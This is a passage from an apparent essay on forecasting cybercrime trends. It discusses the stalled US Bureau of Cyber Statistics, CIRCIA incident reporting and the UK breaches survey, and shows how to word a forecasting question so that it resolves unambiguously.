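A forecaster also needs a yearly total in which these effects would show up. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, recommended a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2023) describes it as a federal statistical agency that would collect, process, analyze and distribute cybersecurity data. Such an agency could ask a random sample of American firms the same questions every year, as the UK government does with British firms. It could then compare the answers with complaints, insurance claims and breach reports to estimate how much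 each source leaves out.

Congress had not created the bureau by October 2025, and Ma (2025) judged progress unlikely in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, a review of the commission's recommendations. President Trump had removed senior statistical officials, and the public had temporarily lost access to some government data, which raised doubts about the integrity of official statistics. Such doubts matter because a statistical series is useful only if people trust it and the agency keeps asking the same questions for many years. Ma also found that nearly a quarter of the commission's fully implemented recommendations had since lost that status, so creating the bureau would not guarantee its survival.

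CIRCIA, the reporting law for critical infrastructure, would supply part of what the bureau was meant to provide, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought it would probably not meet everyone's needs. Mascellino reports that many comments on the draft rule asked for a narrower scope. When CISA introduced its new reporting form in November, it did not say whether companies would use that form for the mandatory reports. If they use a different one, the data series will break again just as it becomes useful.

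### Writing a question that resolves

Until something better exists, forecasters have to use the data series they have, and a badly worded question can waste even a good one. For example, "Will AI-related cybercrime increase in 2026?" doesn't define "AI-related", name a country or specify whether to count crimes or dollars. A forecaster who predicted more attacks and one who predicted more prevented attacks could both claim to have been right. The person resolving the question would probably use the FBI's new AI descriptor, so the answer would depend partly on how many victims thought to mention AI.

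A better question uses the UK survey, which has a random sample and three comparable rounds: "According to the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2026/2027, what percentage of UK businesses were victims of cyber crime in the previous 12 months? The question resolves to the figure in the first published version. It is void if the government has not published the survey by 31 December 2027, or if the government says the figure is not comparable with the 19% for 2025/2026."

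The question specifies one publisher and one number, which leaves little to dispute. Using the first published version prevents a later correction from changing the result. The comparability clause matters most because the survey's designers have changed their questions before, and a change in wording could otherwise decide the outcome. Asking for a percentage is better than asking whether the figure will rise, since a rise from 19% to 20% could easily be chance. Given the survey's margin of error, a forecaster who expects no real change should still allow for anything between roughly 16% and 22%.

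A forecasting question about US losses to business email compromise, for example, could resolve on IC3's annual reports. Its wording should be "losses reported to IC3" rather than "losses".

Neither question mentions AI, so both are useful for judging announcements about it. A forecaster can record an estimate of the UK figure before and after reading that a vendor's AI has stopped a major attack. The figure has fallen by only three points over the three comparable rounds, so a forecaster who changes the estimate by five points after one announcement is predicting a bigger change than the survey has yet recorded.
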